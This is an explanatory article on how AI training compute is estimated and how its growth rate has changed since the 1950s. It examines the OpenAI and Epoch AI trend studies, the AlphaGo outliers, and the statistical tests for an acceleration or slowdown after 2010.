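# Has the growth of AI training compute accelerated? Measurements, causes and forecasts

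## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train an AI model. Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are very long lists of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output. To set the parameters, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It then moves on to the next example, often repeating the process trillions of times.

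Training compute matters because it correlates with what models can do. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly, following a power law, as training compute rises. Developers have since trained models with more and more compute, and some regulators use a fixed amount as a legal threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) that compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Before 2010, it took nearly two years to double. Whether growth has sped up again since then is hard to settle, because developers often don't publish the figure, which leaves outsiders to estimate it, and because the answer depends on which models are included.

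### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, defines it roughly this way in a report on the computing power of the brain. The number of operations is given in FLOP, and the speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Many papers use "FLOPS" for both, which causes confusion.

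The petaflop/s-day is a larger unit for amounts of computation, equal to the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s. Kaplan and colleagues give its value as 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used this unit and compared it to the kilowatt-hour in a footnote, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.

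Two counting conventions can change a compute figure even when the training run is the same. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, which some authors count as one operation and others as two. *Estimation*, the compute section of Epoch AI's database documentation, counts two. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Because chips perform low-precision operations faster, a developer who switches to them can record more FLOP for the same chip-hours.

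Amodei and Hernandez chose to track compute per model, which they argued was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. They rejected two alternatives, the speed of a single chip and the capacity of the biggest data centre. Total capacity can grow without any model getting bigger, since companies use much of it to serve users. For years, developers also could not use many chips to train one model. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on OpenAI's chart came from one to eight graphics chips (GPUs).

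### Counting operations

Anyone who knows a model's design and the amount of training data can count. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the network, the forward pass, multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, so it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. For each layer of the network it takes two calculations of about the same size as the forward one, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before. That makes another 4 FLOP per parameter, and so:

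training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 14,000 petaflop/s-days. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens are counted again for each pass (an epoch).

The formula is a rule of thumb, and its result depends on which parameters are counted. For the original Transformer of 2017, the network design behind today's language models, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. With all 213 million parameters included, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. About 62 million of those parameters are in two embedding tables, which convert words into numbers by looking them up and do no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla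 Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out, while the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice matters less for large models, because the vocabulary stays about the same size while the rest of the network grows.

Two other corrections matter more for recent models. First, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, so only the parameters in those sub-networks should be counted. Second, the rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the text, which rises with the length of the text. This computation is small for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used. By their formula, in a network 10,000 units wide, it would equal all the other computation once passages reached 120,000 tokens.

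### Hardware time

When the design is secret or too complicated, an estimator can start from the machines instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips on the network, and because the work rarely divides evenly among their cores. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs.

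OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies this by 86,400 seconds a day, a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.3, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI took the peak speed from Nvidia's datasheet, assuming the run used 16-bit numbers, and chose the utilisation itself.

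### AlexNet both ways

AlexNet, an image classifier that researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2012, is documented well enough to estimate its training compute by both methods. In its appendix, OpenAI multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through them, by 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, by 2 because a multiply-add is two operations, and by 3 to cover the forward and backward passes. The result is about 470 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

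For the hardware estimate, the AlexNet paper states that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. With a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s per card, 5.5 days and 33% utilisation, OpenAI gets 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (Its printed inputs actually multiply out to 0.0056 and 0.0057, presumably because of rounding along the way.)

The same appendix works out four more systems both ways:

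| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI made the same comparison on a few models it chose itself and found no gap wider than 1.7 times. This agreement is reassuring, but it makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The two estimates for Deep Speech 2 agree so well because OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation for it. At the usual 33%, the hardware figure would be about 0.16, roughly half the count. Amodei was the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper and probably had grounds for the higher number, but an outsider would not have known to use it.

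### How wrong the estimates can be

Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true value. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI later claimed only to be within a factor of 10. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and each grade has an error range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Undisclosed compute has become a larger problem since 2024.

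An error that inflates every model's compute estimate by the same factor doesn't change the measured growth rate. An error at one end of the period does, and the effect is larger over shorter periods. Suppose that true growth is 4x a year and someone overestimates the last model's compute threefold. Measured between the first and last models, growth comes out at 4.5x a year over ten years, but 6.9x a year over two. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of the noise, but claims about a recent acceleration rest on short periods and few models, so averaging removes less of it.

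Estimators also have to agree on what to count. Pre-training is a model's first training, on a very large dataset. Post-training is the further training, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), that shapes its behaviour and reasoning. Epoch AI counts the final training run, which produces the released model, but not the experiments before it, partly because developers seldom report those. It records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column.

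Estimates of training compute for the same program can differ enough to put it in quite different places on the trend. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed compute rising 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A later table from Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 200 times less. Part of the gap may come from whether the estimates count the games the program played against itself to produce training data, which took most of its compute.

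### Reading a growth rate

Training compute in Epoch AI's table ranges from 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP for a small network from 2010 to 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. On a linear chart with Grok 4 one metre high, GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, would be 0.6 millimetres high and AlexNet about a nanometre. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, usually ten. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

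The same growth rate can be expressed in several ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the trend for large language models as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
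| 1.4x | 24 months | 0.15 | 5.7x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000x |

Doubling times make fast trends look closer together than they are. After five years, training compute that doubles every 5.2 months will have grown about three times as much as compute that doubles every six months.

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, which appears as a change of slope on the logarithmic chart. It is easy to confuse with a one-off jump, after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher level. In this invented series, all three columns grow 4x a year up to year 3. After that, one continues at 4x, another switches permanently to 8x, and the third gains an extra factor of ten in year 4 and then returns to 4x.

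| Year | Steady 4x | Change of slope to 8x | One-off tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 10,240 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 40,960 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 262,144 | 163,840 |

From year 5 to year 7 the last two columns differ by less than a factor of 3, which is the normal error of a single good estimate, so year 6 alone could not show which one is right. Their forecasts are very different, because the jump is over while the steeper slope keeps doubling its lead over the old trend every year. Fitting one straight line to the jump column is also misleading, because the line has a slope of about 6.2x a year and compute in that column did not grow at that rate in any year.

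In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute grew faster from about 2010, and that very large models from big companies formed a separate, higher trend line from late 2015. They first sorted models into "large-scale" and "regular-scale" by intuition, then found a statistical rule for the split, and they acknowledged that others might interpret the data differently.

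### Which models to count

Most published trends use one of two groups from Epoch AI's database, notable models or frontier models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is more), more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, or historical importance. Staff can also add a model of similar standing at their discretion. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. The *Trends in AI* figure for language models uses a top 5.

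Notable models need not be large. In the summer of 2023, the list gained both Anthropic's Claude 2, at 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and PeptideBERT, a small biology model, at 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, about 80 million times less. A trend line fitted to all notable models follows the middle of this very wide range, which can grow at a different rate from the compute of the largest models.

The slope can also be distorted when a new kind of model catches up with the largest ones. If the training compute of the largest models grows 4x a year, and a new kind of model starts at a hundredth of that compute and catches up in four years, the new kind grows 12.6x a year even though growth at the frontier has not sped up. Something like this seems to have happened with language models. In its 2024 analysis, with data up to May of that year, Epoch AI measured growth of 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010, 5.3x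 for the top 10, and 9.5x for notable language models since mid-2017. It attributed the last figure to language models starting small and reaching the frontier around 2020. Measuring one company at a time avoids mixing early starters with late ones, but leaves few models to fit. The top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew about 5x a year and Meta's about 7x, but the uncertainty range for OpenAI was 3x to 10x.

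The criteria for including models in the database have also changed. In 2024, a model needed 1,000 citations to qualify as notable through citations, and the database's front page, Epoch AI's *AI models*, still lists that threshold. Training cost was not a criterion then, but it has since been added. This rule admits models because they are large, so it may raise the recent end of the trend line. Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models gave growth of 4.7x a year, compared with 4.1x in the 2024 analysis. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and some of the difference could come from the new rule rather than from developers scaling up faster.

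## Growth from the 1950s to 2022 and the acceleration around 2010

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about six months. Over a decade, the first rate would multiply compute about 40 billion times and the second about a million times. Both studies found that compute had previously doubled only about every two years, and that growth sped up sharply around 2010. Their estimates of the later rate differ mostly because they counted different models and stopped in different years.

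### OpenAI's 2018 measurement

OpenAI's chart had 15 systems on it, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. The best-fitting line doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. The comparison was with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, OpenAI calculated, compute would have grown sevenfold since 2012, and it had in fact grown 300,000-fold. (An early version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, had a 3.5-month doubling and an 18-month Moore's law, which would have given twelvefold growth.)

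Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail for an estimate. These criteria suited their aim of tracking the largest runs but left out most of the field. Their appendix lists some influential papers that needed very little compute. The Transformer paper of June 2017 used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 900 times less than OpenAI's estimate for the translation system Google had introduced the year before. Not every system on the chart clearly met the criteria. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2013, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier. With only 15 points, one very low system near the start or one very high system near the end makes the line noticeably steeper.

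OpenAI divided the history into four periods, each with its own limits on the size of a run:

| Period | Typical hardware | Petaflop/s-days | What held runs back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Few researchers used GPUs | Mostly below the chart's range | Slow hardware |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each | 0.001–0.1 | Few had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s each | 0.1–10 | Splitting the data among more chips brought diminishing returns |
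| 2016–2017 | Larger clusters, some with TPUs, and faster connections | Up to about 1,600 (AlphaGo Zero) | New methods raised the limits, at least for some applications |

OpenAI attributed part of the rise to better chips, including TPUs, but more of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for those chips.

In 2019, OpenAI published an addendum on older systems. These ranged from the perceptron, a very early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959, through the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the digit reader LeNet-5, to networks of the late 2000s. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI noted that "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the trend. But it acknowledged that the data excluded expert systems, which had attracted substantial investment but run on hand-written rules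 and need no training.

### The three-eras study

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Their criteria were similar to Epoch AI's for notable models, but they used the older threshold of 1,000 citations and did not consider training cost. They chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement, because these had not had time to gather citations. They dropped a few systems with unusually low compute for their time and fitted a separate line to each period.

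| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2–31.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0–6.2) | 4.4x |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months (4.4–7.9) | 4.1x |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months (7.9–25.6) | 2.2x |

The ranges come from refitting each line 1,000 times to random resamples of the models, with every compute estimate multiplied by a random number between a half and two. The headline doubling time for the years before 2010 is 20 months in the abstract and in Sevilla and colleagues' web summary, and 18 months in the paper's conclusion. Both figures are well inside the range.

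The web summary also states that compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but the trend of doubling every six months would multiply it by only about 17 million in twelve years. The larger figure presumably comes from comparing small models from 2010 with the largest from 2022, which mixes growth over time with the spread between models in any one year.

### Why the doubling time went from 3.4 months to nearly six

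It is tempting to credit the larger sample, but an appendix to the paper rules that out as the main reason. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's window, they had 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI, and got almost the same answer:

| Window | Models | Doubling time | Compute on the fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10^16 to 10^21 |
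| December 2017 – February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10^19 to 10^23 |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

Estimated growth over the whole period is slower than in either part of it because the two parts' trend lines don't meet. As the last column shows, the line for the earlier window ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later one starts about 20 times lower at the same date. A single line through all the data includes that drop, so it is flatter. The earlier window, OpenAI's, closed just after a run of exceptionally large systems, which pulled up the end of its line. Most of the models that followed were more ordinary, so the drop doesn't mean that compute really fell twentyfold.

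Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017, or whether a group of very large models had split off from the main trend in late 2015 and OpenAI had mixed the two. They preferred the second explanation. Either way, ending the data in 2017 made growth look faster than it proved to be over the decade. The disagreement is also smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the 95% range for the 31 models, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes 5.7.

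### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The most extreme of these systems were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from DeepMind. Where they fall in a series matters as much as how large they are. Suppose that someone publishes a model every six months for ten years, each exactly on a trend of 4x a year, and that two extra models appear in year 5 with 100 times the compute of the trend. An ordinary straight-line fit on the logarithmic chart then gives:

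| Years in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6.7x | 4.4 months |
| 0 to 10 | 4.0x | 6.0 months |
| 5 to 10 | 2.4x | 9.5 months |

Training compute for the ordinary models grows at a constant rate throughout. The two outliers raise the end of the early trend line, making it steeper, and the start of the late one, making it flatter. In the full series they fall in the middle, so they raise the whole line without changing its slope.

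Published estimates of growth differed depending on whether they ended or began with the Go programs. OpenAI's trend line ended with them and rose very steeply. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that started from them and found that growth had almost stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. By that comparison, compute was taking more than two years to double, even though compute for the main body of models was growing about as fast as ever.

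Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* measured the effect directly on models in the top 10 by compute. When a single line is fitted from 2010 to May 2024, the growth rate barely changes, at 5.3x a year with or without the two programs, which appeared near the middle of the period. If the line is allowed to bend in 2018, growth after the bend is 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without. Epoch AI left them out as unusual examples of machine learning, given how much of their compute went into simulated games.

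An analysis of record-setting models supports the same conclusion, though it covers very few models. Sevilla and colleagues found seven systems that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months. If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, the count rises to nine, because smaller models that came after them then qualify as records, and the doubling time falls to 7.5 months.

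AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero may not have been outliers. Epoch AI's current table, which gives the much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero mentioned earlier, lists AlphaGo Master at only 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The same table lists Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, ten times more than AlphaGo Zero. With these figures, the widely cited 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shrinks to about 1,400-fold.

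Even without the Go programs, compute grew quickly during OpenAI's period. In Epoch AI's table, it rose about 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, doubling every 3.5 months. But this comparison uses only two models, and GNMT's figure is uncertain. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT, which is about the same, multiplies the compute of a documented run by roughly 32 to account for the larger dataset used to train the production version.

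### The large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues placed the AlphaGo programs in a separate trend of large-scale models that began with the first AlphaGo. They attributed this trend to the larger budgets of big companies. They estimated that these models used 10 to 100 times as much training compute as the main trend in the abstract, and 100 to 1,000 times as much in the conclusion.

They count a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published at around the same time. They fitted this rule to their first, intuitive sorting, and named 13 models, including OpenAI Five, DALL-E and Megatron-LM, that could reasonably go in either group. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but lengthened the doubling time of their compute only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

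This makes the slope of the upper group fairly robust, but it doesn't show that there are two groups, because any single cloud of points also has an upper part. If compute at a given date followed one bell curve, about 22% of models would exceed the 0.76 threshold, and Sevilla and colleagues place 24% of the models from 2016 to 2022 above it.

The two lines were also converging. The large-scale line was about 1,300 times higher than the regular one at the start of 2016, but only about 30 times higher by early 2022. That looks more like a one-off jump, with the rest of the field catching up, than a trend break. The paper's rough cost figures also fall over time, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The paper cites these figures as evidence of a drastic departure in funding, but the decline is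 consistent with AlphaGo Zero having been an exceptional project.

The paper suggests several possible reasons for the slower growth of the large models. One is the global chip shortage, during which GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021. Engineers also had to learn how to divide one model among many machines, and budgets may have reached their limit. Some of the largest models may have stayed secret, and the slowdown might be noise because there are so few data points.

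They wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction between the two groups, and in their web summary they call the three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions. Epoch AI later switched to a simpler definition of frontier models, the top 10, partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

### How firm the break is

The evidence for a break around 2010 is much stronger. If compute had kept doubling every 21.3 months, it would have grown about 100-fold between 2010 and 2022, but the fitted line rises about 60-million-fold. Estimates for old systems may be off by a factor of ten, which is far smaller than the gap of more than 500,000-fold between the two figures.

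The acceleration spans several kinds of AI. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models, 4.8 months for language models and 6.8 months for a mixed group that included speech, robotics and drawing. Only game-playing systems had no consistent trend. Sevilla and colleagues also expected a larger sample to widen the contrast between the periods. It would include more small models, mostly from late in each period because recent papers are easier to find. These additions would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010 and shorten it after 2010 by reducing the weight of large models, whose compute grew more slowly.

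The date of the acceleration is much less certain. The data show no jump when the pace changes, and moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 only changes the later doubling time from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The earlier trend is based on 19 models over 58 years, about one every three years, which is too few to date the change precisely. A gradual acceleration over several years would look much the same, and Epoch AI has raised that possibility.

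Sevilla and colleagues therefore chose 2010 on historical grounds. Researchers had built networks at least as large as AlexNet in the 2000s and roughly as deep by 2010, although many accounts start the deep learning era with AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. AlexNet is also an unconvincing starting point for the growth in compute. In Epoch AI's table, a language model from September 2010 used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, about 150 times as much as a vision network from that May, and another model slightly exceeded AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP two months before AlexNet appeared.

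### Why growth sped up

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, as one would expect if researchers kept spending similar amounts on newer machines. After 2010 it grew 4.4x a year. If chips kept improving by 1.5x a year, the remaining growth of about 3x a year must have come from something else.

GPUs are a plausible cause of the acceleration, but the timing fits poorly. They suit neural networks because they perform many simple operations at once, and OpenAI noted that researchers seldom used them for machine learning before 2012. However, Sevilla and colleagues found a 2005 paper explaining the usefulness of GPUs for machine learning, image networks trained on them by 2006, and a network with 100 million parameters by 2009. A move from ordinary processors to GPUs would also cause a one-off jump in compute, after which growth should return to the pace of chip improvement.

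OpenAI's worked examples show how much of the growth came from sources other than faster chips. Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days, while AlexNet used two GPUs for less than a week. The Google project used roughly 5,400 times as much compute, with 400 times as many chips running for 5 times as long, and each chip was less than 3 times as fast. Few projects of the time were that large. GPUs made large runs affordable, and growth continued because developers bought more of them.

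Research groups had a growing reason to spend more on compute. In 2010 and 2011, deep networks set records in recognising handwritten digits, and a neural language model beat all its competitors on a test built from the *Wall Street Journal*. Speech researchers held a workshop on deep learning in 2009, and by 2012 four leading speech groups had published a joint view that it would bring major advances. This change of opinion came at about the time compute growth accelerated, and before AlexNet's victory in September 2012. The argument that it contributed to the acceleration rests on timing, since nobody has data on what research groups would have spent without those results.

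Compute could also grow this fast because spending started low. Two graphics cards cost very little compared with what a company or a government could spend, so budgets could multiply for years before the expense became significant. Epoch AI calls this a "compute overhang" and tentatively suggests that it lasted from 2010 to 2018. Experiments in that period were small compared with the hardware available, and developers scaled them up quickly once they saw good results. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed better hardware and large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

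The little evidence on budgets is consistent with this. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life, has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Their series starts too late to show whether spending took off around 2010, so the overhang explanation is plausible but has not been directly tested. If it is right, growth at the frontier should have slowed around 2018, when further increases in compute became expensive.

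## Statistical tests for a change of slope after 2010

The acceleration around 2010 was so large that it would show despite almost any error in the data. Any later change was much smaller, so detecting it requires a statistical test. Epoch AI ran several tests in its 2024 analysis, using 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. The 2022 study had used 98 models. The 2024 analysis found no firm evidence that growth had sped up, but it did find that growth slowed among the largest models around 2018.

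### The four curves

Epoch AI fitted four curves to the logarithm of training compute. The simplest is a straight line. A kinked line changes slope once:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T)

Here C(t) is the training compute of a model released at date t, in years, and T is the date of the kink. Before T the last term is zero, and compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year. After T it grows by 10^(b+d). A positive d is an acceleration and a negative d a slowdown, so a fall from 7x to 4x a year means b = 0.85 and d = −0.24. (Epoch AI's tables call this curve "discrete acceleration" even where growth slows.)

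The third curve also has a kink but can jump up or down at T, which adds one parameter, the size of the jump. The fourth is hyperbolic, so its growth rate keeps rising and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date.

### Comparing them

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow the data at least as closely, even if it is only following noise. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty:

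BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

In this formula, n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the curve, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed compute figures would be if the curve were right. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra adjustable number adds 5.8 points, so it improves the score only if the closer fit lowers it by more than that. If one curve scores 10 points lower than another, the odds in its favor are very roughly 150 to 1.

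Epoch AI used cross-validation to test how well each curve predicted the training compute of models it had not been fitted to. It split the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them and measured the curve's error on the tenth, then repeated this until it had left out each group once.

Epoch AI also refitted every curve to 1,000 random resamples of the models, using the bootstrap, a method the 2022 study had used for its uncertainty ranges. Each resample repeats some models and omits others, so the share of resamples in which a curve beats the straight line shows how much that result depends on a few particular models.

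The break date was chosen by trying different dates and keeping the one with the lowest BIC, as long as at least ten models remained on each side. A search like this will find a break even in noise. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), a paper that compares AI systems' judgement of research experiments with that of human experts, reports a trend with an apparent break. Its F-statistic, which measures how much two separate lines improve on one, is 7.2. That would have been significant with as few as eight models if the date had been fixed in advance. Because the date came from a search, *TasteVal* used a bootstrap test, which gave a p-value of 0.12, too high to count as a break.

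### Notable models

For all notable models, the straight line's 4.1x a year has a 90% range of 3.7x to 4.6x. None of the alternatives clearly improves on it:

| Curve | BIC compared with straight line (lower is better) | Bootstrap samples in which it beat the line | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | – | 3.27 |
| Kinked | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 |
| Kinked with jump | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 |
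| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 |

The cross-validation error is the average squared difference, in orders of magnitude, between the compute the line predicts and the compute a model actually used. An error of 3.27 means that the line is typically off by a factor of about 64. With so much scatter, a change of slope has to be large or last for many years to be detectable.

The best-fitting kinked line steepens in December 2018, to growth of 5.6x a year. But the 90% range for the date of the kink covers most of the period, from November 2013 to October 2023, and the 90% range for the later growth rate is 3.9x to 107,494x a year. The upper figure presumably comes from samples in which the kink falls so late that the slope after it depends on only a few months of models.

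The straight line's BIC advantage over the kinked line may also be smaller than it looks. A kinked line has two more parameters than a straight one, but the BIC scores and p-values that Epoch AI published are consistent with each other only if it penalized the kinked line for three. The larger penalty is defensible because searching for the date of the kink gives the line more freedom to fit the data. With a penalty for two, the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.4, which is practically a tie.

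The bootstrap shares are misleading in the opposite direction, because resampling makes a flexible curve look better than it is. The curve can bend towards the models that a sample happens to repeat. The curve with a jump scores +9.5 on the real data, which is outside the 90% range of its bootstrap scores (−13.1 to +9.0). I therefore put little weight on the 42% and 46% shares.

Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

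### The slowdown among the largest models

The result was much clearer for the top 10 models. Both curves with a break did better than the straight line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The hyperbolic curve did worse in every sample, which is good evidence against steadily accelerating growth at the frontier between 2010 and 2024.

| Curve | BIC without the two Go programs | Later growth (90% range) | BIC with them | Later growth (90% range) |
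|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 0 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Kinked | −20.9 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | −37.9 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
| Kinked with jump | −19.2 | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) | −44.2 | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) |
| Hyperbolic | +39.1 | – | +36.7 | – |

Epoch AI preferred the kinked line fitted without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which puts the slowdown in January 2018, plus or minus 18 months. The lower figure of 3.3x has weaker support, because when the Go programs are included, the curve with a jump scores better than the plain kink, and its later growth is 4.4x.

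Epoch AI's revisions are also evidence against 3.3x. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* put both Go programs above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model. Epoch AI's current table gives much lower figures. By those figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model at its release, and including the two programs should barely distort the trend.

Even the preferred result is less certain than the odds of about 35,000 to 1 for a kink implied by its BIC score. In cross-validation, the kink reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, so a typical prediction is off by a factor of 5.2 instead of 5.3. The odds are also calculated as if every AI model were separate evidence, but Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in the total for models built on it. Google's PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva therefore appear as four entries of 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, although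 nearly all of that compute comes from one training run.

The growth estimate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and growth since 2010 stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x a year, but its 2022 definition of large-scale models gave 3.7x a year on the same data.

Growth in training compute slowed at the frontier while growth across all notable models, if anything, sped up. For models released before June 2020, Epoch AI measured growth of 6.9x a year at the frontier and 3.2x for all notable models. Extending the data to May 2024 lowered the first figure to 5.3x and raised the second to 4.1x. Smaller projects' growth rates were catching up with the frontier's, so a steeper line for notable models after 2020 would not have meant that the largest runs were growing faster.

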